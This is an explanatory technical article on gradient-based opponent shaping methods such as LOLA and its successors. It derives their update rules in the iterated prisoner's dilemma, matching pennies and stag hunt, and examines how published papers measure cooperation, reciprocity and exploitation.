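# Test games for gradient-based opponent shaping, and how robust the reported cooperation is

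## What is gradient-based opponent shaping, and what counts as cooperation?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where several programs ("agents") learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A shaping agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what another agent learns. Gradient-based methods use calculus to work out how the other agent's next learning step would change if the shaping agent's behaviour changed slightly, and they add that effect to an ordinary learning rule. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, LOLA, which takes its name from the paper's title. The other agent is called an "opponent" by convention, but it may just as well be a partner.

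Interest in these methods comes from social dilemmas, above all the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In most of this literature, both get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting gains a player one point whatever the other does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. When the game repeats, ordinary learners usually end up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly end up cooperating. Most of the evidence for opponent shaping consists of results like this from a handful of small games, so interpreting it depends heavily on what each paper means by "cooperating".

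### Returns, gradients and the naive learner

An agent's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. Its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. A memory-one policy depends only on both players' moves in the previous round, so in a two-action game five probabilities describe it completely: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In larger games, the parameters are the weights of a neural network.

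A learning player tries to increase its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. A reward t rounds ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.96, the usual value for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a reward 17 rounds away counts about half as much as one now, so later retaliation can still substantially lower a player's return. Papers often multiply the return by 1 − γ, so that a player who gets −1 in every round scores −1.

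Write V¹(θ¹, θ²) for player 1's expected return and V² for player 2's. Both depend on both players' parameters. A naive learner ignores half of that dependence. It follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to player 1's parameters, the direction in which a small change raises V¹ fastest, and δ is the step size. In a memory-one matrix game, this gradient can be computed exactly. In other games, the agent estimates it with a policy gradient. It plays a batch of episodes, then makes each action more likely in proportion to how far the return that followed exceeded a baseline.

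### The LOLA update

LOLA replaces V¹(θ¹, θ²) with V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), the return that player 1 would get after player 2 had taken one more naive step. That step is Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²), and η is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that player 1 assumes player 2 to have. Since V² depends on θ¹, so does the step, and player 1 can therefore influence it. For two players Foerster and colleagues arrive at this rule:

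θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term added is the naive learner's update, and the second is the shaping term. In the shaping term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much player 1 would gain or lose from each possible change in player 2's parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, player 1 gains when player 2 cooperates more. The mixed second derivative ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in player 1's policy would alter player 2's self-interested update. Their product gives the changes in player 1's policy that make that update better for player 1. The look-ahead rate η sets the weight of the shaping term, and at η = 0 only naive learning remains.

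In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, player 2 gains exactly one point by defecting, whatever player 1 does, so player 2's gradient does not depend on player 1's parameters. The mixed derivative is therefore zero, and LOLA reduces to naive learning. The derivative can be nonzero only when the game repeats and player 1's later moves can depend on player 2's earlier ones.

Player 1 maximises only its own return, V¹, so any cooperation arises because inducing player 2 to cooperate raises that return. The rule requires player 2's parameters and return function, though Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that infers the parameters from player 2's observed actions. When exact values cannot be computed, the mixed derivative must also be estimated from samples, as a product of two noisy quantities, one for each player. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes.

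### Three forms of the same update

The rule above is an approximation, and papers that use the name LOLA differ in how much they approximate. The derivation starts from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the return after player 2's step with V¹ + (Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂V¹. Differentiating this with respect to θ¹ gives three terms: the own-return gradient, the shaping term, and (∇₁∇₂V¹)Δθ², which adjusts player 1's policy to player 2's update without trying to change that update. The 2017 paper dropped the third term because LOLA is about shaping, which left the original two-term form. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restored it, giving the full Taylor form. Exact LOLA skips the expansion and differentiates V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) directly.

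(The label invites confusion. The 2017 paper's "LOLA-Ex" uses exact gradients where its other version uses samples, but the rule is still the two-term one.)

The tandem game, which Letcher and colleagues built to expose a weakness of LOLA, illustrates these differences. Two riders face opposite ways on one bicycle and push with forces x and y. Rider 1 wants to minimise (x + y)² − 2x, and rider 2 wants to minimise (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of zero. At a learning rate and look-ahead rate of 0.1, the full Taylor form settles where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. By the same algebra, the original form settles at 5/4 and exact LOLA at 21/16. In all three cases both riders push too hard, because each updates as if the other will give way. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

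Here the forms differ only in degree. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found one game, chicken, in which the full Taylor form and exact LOLA learn opposite behaviour. Readers can't tell from the label alone which form a paper ran. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), for example, still states LOLA in its two-term version.

### The methods that recur

Most later methods repair one particular defect of LOLA.

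- SOS, or Stable Opponent Shaping, is Letcher and colleagues' answer to the tandem game. It multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1, and shrinks that number when shaping would pull against the rest of the update or when learning is close to a resting point. With the number at 0, what remains is an older method called LookAhead, which mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That is fair evidence that the shaping term is what produces the cooperation.
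- Higher-order LOLA deals with a false assumption. Two LOLA agents each model the other as a naive learner, and neither is one. Second-order LOLA assumes a LOLA opponent, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order opponent, and so on, but the sequence does not always converge.
- COLA, for Consistent LOLA, goes straight for the end of that sequence. Willi and colleagues train neural networks to output a pair of updates, each of which is the correct shaping response to the other.
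- POLA, or proximal LOLA, comes from Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. LOLA can respond differently to two sets of parameters that produce identical behaviour. POLA limits how far the behaviour moves at each step, where LOLA limits how far the parameters move, and in its ideal form this removes the discrepancy.
- LOLA-DiCE makes exact LOLA workable with sampled games. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, built an estimator that software can differentiate repeatedly, so an agent can look ahead through one or several of the opponent's learning steps. It worked with batches of 64.
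- Model-free shapers do without the derivative of the opponent's update. In M-FOS, which Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced, a whole episode of the game counts as one move in a larger "meta-game" that lasts as long as the opponent's learning run. The shaper learns by trial and error, over many such runs, which sequence of policies pays best. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes this as separating the task of shaping from the task of playing.

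Strictly speaking, M-FOS is not a gradient-based opponent-shaping method, but it is the natural comparison because it can plan across a hundred of the opponent's updates, while LOLA usually looks ahead only one.

### Four things that papers report as cooperation

Most headline results come from self-play, in which an agent trains or plays against a partner that uses the same learning method. Although they use the same method, the two agents usually have separate parameters and separate random starts. In this setting, "cooperation" may mean that the pair earned a high joint reward, that each agent learned something like tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then repeat the other player's last move), or that the agents cooperate whatever happens. The word sometimes also refers to a different kind of result, a high score against a learner that the agent is exploiting.

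Joint reward in self-play does not distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players never see a defection, so they cooperate in every round, just as two unconditional cooperators do. The difference matters when the partner is a self-interested learner, which does best to cooperate throughout against tit-for-tat but to defect against an unconditional cooperator. Mutual cooperation with an unconditional cooperator therefore lasts only until the learner tries defecting. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues aim for reciprocity-based cooperation, meaning cooperation if and only if others cooperate.

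The experimenter can separate them by freezing the trained policy and playing it against a scripted opponent that always defects. The scores below follow from the payoffs given earlier, with γ = 0.96 and returns multiplied by 1 − γ.

| Frozen policy | Against a copy of itself | Against always-defect | Against always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | −2.04 | −1 |
| Always cooperate | −1 | −3 | −1 |
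| Always defect | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, but opening with defection | −2 | −2 | −0.96 |

Only the always-defect column distinguishes the top two rows. That column is not enough by itself, because a policy that always defects does best on that test. Zhao and colleagues therefore count a pair as having found tit-for-tat in the memory-one game only if the agents earn more than 80% of the best possible joint reward and each cooperates with a probability below 0.65 after the other has defected. They admit that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Memory-one policies can also be checked by reading their five probabilities directly. This isn't possible for neural networks that remember the whole game, so Zhao and colleagues tested those against a scripted defector.

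Earlier papers were less careful or had different aims. In the DiCE paper, Foerster and colleagues plot only the joint average return per step, which shows that the joint reward is high but not what kind of policy produces it. Willi and colleagues report that COLA reaches a near-optimal total payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without finding proper tit-for-tat, although at high look-ahead rates its policies resemble a noisier version of tit-for-tat. A pair of agents can therefore come close to the best joint reward without strict reciprocity.

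The reverse also happens. The 2017 LOLA paper reports both the percentage of tit-for-tat play and the average reward, which for its naive learners are 20.8% and −1.98. If a fifth of those runs had ended in cooperative tit-for-tat and the rest in defection, the average reward would have been about −1.8, so the percentage must count something looser than cooperative tit-for-tat. The last row of the table shows one possible explanation, in which two players always copy each other but open with defection, and so keep defecting.

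Self-play also doesn't show whether agents would cooperate with a partner other than the one they trained with. Cross-play tests this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Playing the agents against a scripted defector doesn't test it, because two agents may both punish defection and still have learned incompatible strategies.

Exploitation is easier to spot, provided a paper reports the two players' scores separately. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS averaged −0.51, better than the score for mutual cooperation, and the naive learner averaged −2.14, worse than the score for mutual defection. Their mean, −1.33, would look like fairly successful cooperation on a joint-reward plot. Two M-FOS agents trained together scored −1.01 each. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes exploitation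 as the common result of training against naive learners, and reciprocity as the result of training M-FOS agents against each other.

In one sense, the exploited learner does cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains the strategy that M-FOS found against a stronger opponent, one that always plays its best response. The strategy, called extortion, answers defection with defection, and usually but not always answers cooperation with cooperation. The victim's best response is still to cooperate, so extortion induces cooperation on unequal terms. Testing such a policy against a scripted cooperator would distinguish it from tit-for-tat, because extortion sometimes defects against a cooperator, but testing it against a scripted defector would not.

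At least one paper has mistaken exploitation for cooperation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that M-FOS guides a naive partner "toward socially optimal cooperation" in the coin game, a grid game in which a player can take the other's coins at the other's expense. But in Lu and colleagues' results for that pairing, M-FOS scored 44.26 and its partner scored −24.62. Their combined score of 19.64 is less than half of the 41 points that two M-FOS agents earned together.

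## What does the iterated prisoner's dilemma show?

LOLA first produced cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and most later methods start from the same game. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, pairs of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The two that matter here are both players always defecting, which averages −2 per round for each, and both playing tit-for-tat, which averages −1. The experiments test which of the two a pair of learners reaches from roughly random play. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) uses a simplified version with only two parameters that still has both equilibria.

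### The payoffs and the exact value

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The four outcomes of a round are CC, CD, DC and DD, with player 1's move first. Player 1's five probabilities of cooperating are x₀ on the opening move and x_CC, x_CD, x_DC and x_DD after each outcome. Player 2's probabilities use y in place of x. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) for player 1 but (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) for player 2, because player 2 copies player 1's move, which is the first letter.

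These ten numbers settle the value of the game. The opening moves give the probabilities of the first round's four outcomes:

p₀ = (x₀y₀, x₀(1 − y₀), (1 − x₀)y₀, (1 − x₀)(1 − y₀))

After any outcome s, the same pattern with x_s and y_s in place of x₀ and y₀ gives the probabilities for the next round. The four rows that result form a transition matrix P. With player 1's payoffs listed as r¹ = (−1, −3, 0, −2), the expected return is

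V¹ = p₀ᵀ(r¹ + γPr¹ + γ²P²r¹ + …) = p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹r¹

where I is the identity matrix. Player 2's value uses r² = (−1, 0, −3, −2) instead. (The appendix in which Foerster and colleagues derive this has a sign slip in the third column of P, which should hold (1 − x_s)y_s.) Two tit-for-tat players never leave CC, so each earns −1/(1 − 0.96) = −25, or −1 after multiplying by 1 − γ.

The formula is exact, so sampling noise can't explain a failure to cooperate. But when the players do cooperate, the result shows what the learning rule does with perfect information, including the other player's policy.

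### Why a single round leaves nothing to shape

Suppose the players meet once, and cooperate with probabilities p and q. Averaging over the four outcomes gives

V¹ = −2 − p + 2q and V² = −2 − q + 2p

In a single round, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Neither V¹ nor V² therefore contains a product of p and q. Because the mixed derivative ∂²V²/∂p∂q is zero, the original LOLA rule reduces to naive learning. The full Taylor form and exact LOLA do too, since V¹ has no product term either. All of these rules learn to defect, so shaping in the repeated game has to work through conditional play, such as tit-for-tat.

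The zero mixed derivative depends on these payoffs. With the textbook values of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The mixed derivative is then −1, so LOLA's shaping term is not zero even in a single round. But the term pushes player 1 towards defection, because player 2 gains less by defecting when player 1 defects.

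### How much reciprocity makes cooperation pay

Let player 1 cooperate with probability a after player 2 has cooperated, and with probability b after player 2 has defected. Let player 2 cooperate with some fixed probability q in every round, regardless of history. One extra act of cooperation costs player 2 a point now. It also raises player 1's chance of cooperating in the next round by a − b, which is worth 2 points, discounted by 0.96. Player 2 gains from cooperating more only if

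2 × 0.96 × (a − b) > 1

so a − b must exceed about 0.52. Against tit-for-tat the gap is 1, and each point spent on cooperating brings back 1.92. Against an unconditional cooperator the gap is 0 and the point is simply lost.

The result also covers a player 2 who reacts to player 1's last move. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) prove this for the game without discounting in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. In that game, both parts of a player's gradient change sign when the other player's gap passes the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit. With LOLA's payoffs this threshold is 1/2, and discounting with γ = 0.96 raises it to 0.52. Since the gap can't exceed 1, no policy of this kind makes cooperating more rewarding than defecting unless γ is above 1/2. Foerster and colleagues chose 0.96 because cooperation is known to need long horizons.

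Random policies cooperate about half the time in every state, so they start at a − b = 0, where cooperating more only lowers a player's payoff. Two naive learners restricted to policies of this kind can't learn to cooperate from that start. A player facing a gap below 0.52 lowers both its own a and its own b. The gap can't exceed a, which starts at 0.5 and only falls, so the gap never reaches 0.52 for either player.

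Naive learners sometimes learn to cooperate in this game. Zhao and colleagues note that naive learning can find tit-for-tat if it starts close enough to it. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 naive gradient learners, each playing all the others, with starting policies spread over the whole range of a and b. The population ended in defection when learning rates were equal, but in generous tit-for-tat when they were unequal. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and sometimes cooperates after the opponent defects. The slow learners had kept a high a until b had collapsed across the population, and by then reciprocating earned a higher payoff. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that learners that estimate the value of each action, instead of following a policy gradient, move from constant defection to Pavlov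 if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. Pavlov cooperates after both players make the same move and defects otherwise. So the defecting baseline in the LOLA experiments applies to pairs of gradient learners that start near random, and shaping is one of several routes to cooperation.

### How the shaping term widens the gap

The same example shows what LOLA adds. Keep player 2 unconditional, treat the probabilities themselves as the parameters, and multiply returns by 1 − γ. Player 2's naive step is then

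Δq = η(1.92(a − b) − 1)

Raising a makes this step more cooperative, and raising b makes it less so. Player 1 gains 2 − 0.96(a − b) per unit of q, which is always positive. The shaping term is the product of these two effects (times player 1's own step size), which is +1.92η(2 − 0.96(a − b)) for a and the negative of that for b.

Player 1's own-return gradient works against this, because it includes only the return player 1 loses by cooperating. At the random start, with a, b and q all at 0.5, this gradient is −0.48 for both a and b, while the shaping term is +3.84η for a and −3.84η for b. So b falls for any look-ahead rate η, and a rises if η is above 0.125 in these units. Once the gap between a and b passes 0.52, player 2's naive step changes sign and it starts learning to cooperate. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results in the full five-probability game, where LOLA, from near-random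 starts and with a large enough look-ahead rate, always moved towards cooperating if and only if the opponent had just cooperated.

The same push doesn't apply to the opening move, because player 2's choice of q doesn't depend on that move. Opening with cooperation benefits a player only once the other player reciprocates.

Nothing described so far pushes a all the way to 1. If a = 0.7 and b = 0, then, ignoring the opening round, player 2 averages −1.6 by always cooperating and −2 by always defecting, so cooperating is still the better choice. When player 2 cooperates, player 1 averages −0.7, which beats the −1 of mutual cooperation. This is extortion, and nothing in the shaping term prevents it against a naive learner. When both players are LOLA agents, player 2 also develops a gap. Once that gap exceeds 0.52, cooperating more raises player 1's own return too, and the ordinary gradient starts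 pushing a upwards.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) reached a similar two-part explanation by experiment, using the same payoffs with 2 added to each. In their account, shaping a naive learner moves an agent from defection towards extortion, and meeting another extortionist then moves it towards cooperation. LOLA gets both effects because the naive learner it simulates starts from the other LOLA agent's current policy. That learner still behaves much like the real opponent after one simulated step but not after many, so simulating many steps should remove the second effect.

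Meulemans and colleagues tested LOLA agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients and 64 random seeds. Agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while agents that looked many steps ahead earned low rewards. Because low rewards could also result from constant defection, they froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy extorted the learner, which indicates that the two LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other. Adding the ordinary own-return gradient back into the update improved their results. This explanation is well supported, and it implies that LOLA agents cooperate in this game only if they model each other's learning a short way ahead.

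### What the 2017 experiments found

Foerster and colleagues trained each kind of pair 50 times with a discount factor of γ = 0.96. Some pairs used exact gradients and others estimated them from sampled games.

| Pair, in self-play | Tit-for-tat | Mean reward per round | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 |
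| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 |

The difference in reward is large. LOLA does somewhat worse on both measures when it uses sampling, and the outcome is less predictable, but it still does far better than either naive pair.

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such episodes, the researchers were surprised that the agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. The update rule doesn't specify tit-for-tat, but the strategy is easy to find in this game. A policy consists of five probabilities, so only 32 policies are deterministic, and from a random start the shaping term already favours returning cooperation and punishing defection.

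Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the rewards in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They reran the exact-gradient experiment before using LOLA as a baseline, and obtained −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners. They report only rewards, so they did not check the tit-for-tat figure.

Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence on that point by publishing the learned probabilities for each state, averaged over 20 runs and both agents. LOLA with a table of five probabilities cooperated with probability 1.00 on the opening move and whenever the other agent had just cooperated, and with probability 0.00 whenever the other had just defected. An average of 1.00 makes it very unlikely that any run behaved differently. They used exact LOLA, whereas the 2017 paper used the two-term rule, and they report results for the best learning rates they found.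 Their result therefore shows what LOLA can do in this game when tuned, but not that it does so at any reasonable setting.

They also varied the payoffs through a "cooperation factor" f. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 − f/2 and raises the other player's by f/2, and f = 4/3 gives LOLA's game on a different scale. By the argument above, at γ = 0.96 the gap needed to make cooperation worthwhile ranges from 0.26 at f = 1.6 to 0.85 at f = 1.1. LOLA with tabular policies found tit-for-tat at all five values tested in that range. When f was below 1, so that two cooperators do worse than two defectors, every method always defected. This control rules out a learning rule that favours whichever action is labelled "cooperate".

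### What does the tit-for-tat percentage measure?

Foerster and colleagues don't explain how they scored the first column of the results above. It can't be the share of the 50 runs that ended in tit-for-tat, because that share would be a multiple of 2%, and three of the four figures aren't. The plots of the naive learners' final policies show them defecting in every state, so they weren't copying each other after an opening defection, which the previous section raised as a possibility.

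A scoring rule that fits much better counts each of the five states in each run as a success if both players act there as tit-for-tat would. Two constant defectors succeed only in the state that follows mutual defection, because in each of the others tit-for-tat has at least one player cooperate. They therefore score 20%, the same as the sampled naive learners. The rule also gives 250 items to count, from 50 runs with five states each. The 2017 results contain eight percentages of this type, four of them for matching pennies, and seven are whole multiples of 1/250. The exception is 81.0%, so the rule remains a reconstruction.

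If it is right, the scale behaves oddly:

| Pair | States matching tit-for-tat | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 20% | −2 |
| Always cooperate | 40% | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat, but opening with defection | 80% | −2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | −1 |

A pair can score 80% for tit-for-tat without ever cooperating, or 40% while always cooperating, so the percentage has to be read together with the reward. If LOLA's 81.0% came from a mixture of perfect tit-for-tat pairs and constant defectors, about 24% of the pairs would be defectors and the mean reward would be −1.24. The reported −1.06 is much better, so nearly all the pairs must have been cooperating most of the time. Most of the mismatches with tit-for-tat would then be in states that follow a defection, which a cooperating pair seldom visits. On this reading, how the agents respond to defection is the least certain part of the 2017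 result.

Zhao and colleagues state two conditions: the joint reward must exceed 80% of the best possible, and the probability of cooperating after a defection must be below 0.65. Their scale sets mutual defection at zero, so with LOLA's payoffs the first condition requires a mean reward above −1.2.

The second condition is too lenient, though. Two agents that open with cooperation, always return it, and forgive 60% of defections pass both tests, but their gap is only 0.4. An opponent that always defects against such an agent averages about −0.8, better than the −1 it would get by cooperating, so a naive learner would learn to exploit it. If an agent always returns cooperation, cooperating with it is better than always defecting only when its forgiveness rate is below about 0.48. The tabular LOLA policies reported in the same paper are far from this limit, so the leniency doesn't undermine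 that result, but it could matter for policies that reciprocate less sharply.

The gap a − b, which Wolfe and Plotkin call the degree of reciprocity, would be a more informative measure. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both unconditional policies, and it can be compared directly with the 0.52 that a self-interested opponent needs. It would have to appear with the opening move, because a pair that opens with defection and then copies perfectly also has a gap of 1. A large gap also doesn't show that the terms are fair, because the extortionist with a = 0.7 and b = 0 has a gap of 0.7, well above the threshold.

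### What the game leaves out

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is a single labelled action. A learner has to work out when to cooperate, but not how, and it sees immediately and without error whether the other player cooperated. In most settings, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour spread over many steps. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* contrasts the matrix game with the coin game, where agents learn from high-dimensional states and must combine several actions. Success in the matrix game is evidence that a method can solve the incentive problem when the game already specifies which actions are cooperative.

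Each player remembers only the previous round. Foerster and colleagues justify this with a theorem by William Press and Freeman Dyson, which shows that a longer memory makes no additional payoffs available against a fixed memory-one policy. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) relies on the same theorem. The theorem doesn't imply that learners with longer memories would find the same policies, and LOLA becomes less reliable when neural networks represent the policies. Short memory also makes tit-for-tat vulnerable to mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average about −1.5 per round until another accident breaks the pattern. A player that remembered more of the game could treat the first defection as a mistake.

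The payoffs are also symmetric. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains each player one point, so neither has to accept a smaller gain than the other. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other player's by a fixed amount, whatever the other player does. This is why reciprocity becomes worthwhile at a single threshold, 0.52.

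## What do matching pennies, stag hunt and chicken add?

LOLA's shaping term has no effect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with LOLA's payoffs. In matching pennies, stag hunt and chicken, a player's better action depends on what the other player does, so the term has an effect even in a single round, and its direction is easy to calculate. It pushes the players towards a stable equilibrium in matching pennies, towards cooperation in stag hunt, and towards a collision in chicken. All three games are still used as tests, in Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournaments and, with language-model agents, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025).

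### The shaping term in a single round

Let player 1 choose heads, stag or swerve with probability p, and let player 2 choose the same action with probability q. Treat p and q themselves as the parameters. Player 2's return then contains nothing more complicated than the product pq, so the mixed derivative ∂²V²/∂p∂q is a constant, k. It measures how much more player 2 gains from choosing the action when player 1 always chooses it than when player 1 never does. In the original LOLA rule, player 1's shaping term is

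ηk × ∂V¹/∂q

times player 1's own step size, where η is the look-ahead rate. With the payoffs given for each game below, this works out as follows.

| Game | Own-return gradient for p | k | Shaping term for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | 2(2q − 1) | −4 | −8η(2p − 1) |
| Stag hunt | 4q − 3 | 4 | 16ηp |
| Chicken | 99 − 100q | −100 | −100η(101 − 100p) |

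The signs in the last two rows don't depend on the exact payoffs. A player gains when the other hunts stag more often in stag hunt or swerves more often in chicken, so in both games ∂V¹/∂q is positive and the shaping term has the sign of k. That sign is positive in every stag hunt, because a partner who hunts stag makes hunting stag more attractive, and negative in every game of chicken, because an opponent who swerves makes swerving less attractive.

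In this notation, the full Taylor form's extra term is (∂²V¹/∂p∂q)Δq, which anticipates player 2's step Δq. Exact LOLA gives the same update here because V¹ is linear in q, so a first-order expansion is exact, at least while the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1.

### Matching pennies: stability, but nothing to cooperate on

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The payoffs always sum to zero, so no outcome is better than another for both players. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability one half, because the opponent can exploit any bias.

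Naive learners chase each other around this equilibrium. Player 1 moves towards whichever side player 2 favours, and player 2 moves away from whichever side player 1 favours. In the plane of p and q, this motion is a rotation, and because each step is a short straight line, the players drift outwards. LOLA's term, −8η(2p − 1), is negative when p is above 1/2 and positive when p is below it, and the same calculation gives −8η(2q − 1) for player 2. Both players are pulled back to 50/50. The motive is still selfish: if player 1 leans towards heads, player 2's next step will be towards tails, which costs player 1 points. With the step size and look-ahead rate both at 0.05, naive learners move about 2% further from the equilibrium at every step, while LOLA agents move about 2% closer. (At very high look-ahead rates, Willi and colleagues found that LOLA mostly fails to converge.)

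Foerster and colleagues tested the repeated game. Each policy again had five probabilities, the discount factor was 0.9, and each kind of pair trained 50 times. The mean reward was zero for every pair, as it must be when two players of the same kind play a zero-sum game.

| Pair, in self-play | Playing the equilibrium | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, exact gradients | 98.8% | 0.02 |
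| LOLA, sampled gradients | 93.2% | 0.06 |
| Naive, exact gradients | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 13.2% | 0.19 |

Like the tit-for-tat percentages, these probably count states rather than whole runs. A state would count if both players' probabilities in it were close to 1/2. The standard deviations and the plotted policies also indicate that LOLA is more stable, and neither depends on how the percentages were counted. In the plots, the naive learners with exact gradients finish close to always-heads or always-tails in most states, as the outward drift would predict.

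The result is strong evidence that LOLA stabilises learning, but weak evidence about shaping. In a zero-sum game V² = −V¹, so the extra term in the full Taylor form equals the shaping term, and here both are −8η(2p − 1). An agent that only anticipated its opponent's next step, without trying to influence it, would therefore be pushed towards 50/50 by a term of the same size. LookAhead is such a method, and *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) cites a proof that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games if the learning rates are small enough. LookAhead mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so success at matching pennies doesn't predict success there.

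An agent that settles at 50/50 also averages zero against any opponent, even one with an obvious bias. This may be why LOLA finished only near the middle in matching pennies, despite having the highest return in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament.

### Stag hunt: a partner worth trusting

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In Lee and colleagues' version, a joint stag is worth 4 to each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. In a third, unstable equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag, so the obstacle to cooperation is the risk of hunting stag alone.

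Player 1's return is V¹ = 4pq + 3(1 − p), so its gradient with respect to p is 4q − 3. A naive learner therefore moves towards stag only if q, the probability that its partner hunts stag, is above 3/4. Two naive learners that start near 50/50 end up hunting hare.

The shaping term is 16ηp, which is never negative. By hunting stag more, player 1 makes stag more attractive to player 2, and player 1 profits when player 2 joins in. When both players have the same probability p, the total gradient is

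4p − 3 + 16ηp

which is positive when p exceeds 3/(4 + 16η). At η = 0.25 the threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/8, and any η above 1/8 is enough to send a pair that starts at 50/50 towards stag. For starting points spread evenly over all combinations of p and q, the share that leads to a joint stag rises from 12.5% for naive learners to about 72% for LOLA at η = 0.25.

Stag hunt separates shaping from anticipation, which matching pennies can't do. The extra term in the full Taylor form, which represents anticipation, is 4η(4p − 3). It is negative below p = 3/4, because player 1 expects player 2 to drift towards hare and follows. Anticipation without shaping leaves the threshold at exactly 3/4. With both terms, the threshold is (3 + 12η)/(4 + 32η), or 1/2 at η = 0.25. So only the shaping term lowers the threshold, and the anticipation term partly offsets that reduction.

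The shaping term can also keep an agent hunting stag alone. Suppose player 1 always hunts stag and player 2 always hunts hare. Player 1's gradient is then 16η − 3, which is positive when η exceeds about 0.19, so player 1 keeps hunting stag and scores 0 when hunting hare would score 3. This works if player 2 is a naive learner, because the best reply to a committed stag hunter is to hunt stag too, but if player 2 never changes, the loss is permanent.

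### The few published tests on stag hunt

Few published tests apply gradient-based shaping to stag hunt, and not all of them use standard LOLA. The most detailed is in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026). It uses Meta-MAPG, a relative of LOLA that looks several learning steps ahead and accounts for an agent's own future updates as well as its partner's. Pairs of agents started from each point on a 21 × 21 grid of policies for the single-round game. Both agents learned to hunt stag from 27.0% of the starting points under ordinary policy gradients and from 42.6% under Meta-MAPG. The additional starting points that led to stag lay along the boundary between the stag and hare outcomes. No starting point that led to stag under ordinary learning led to hare under Meta-MAPG.

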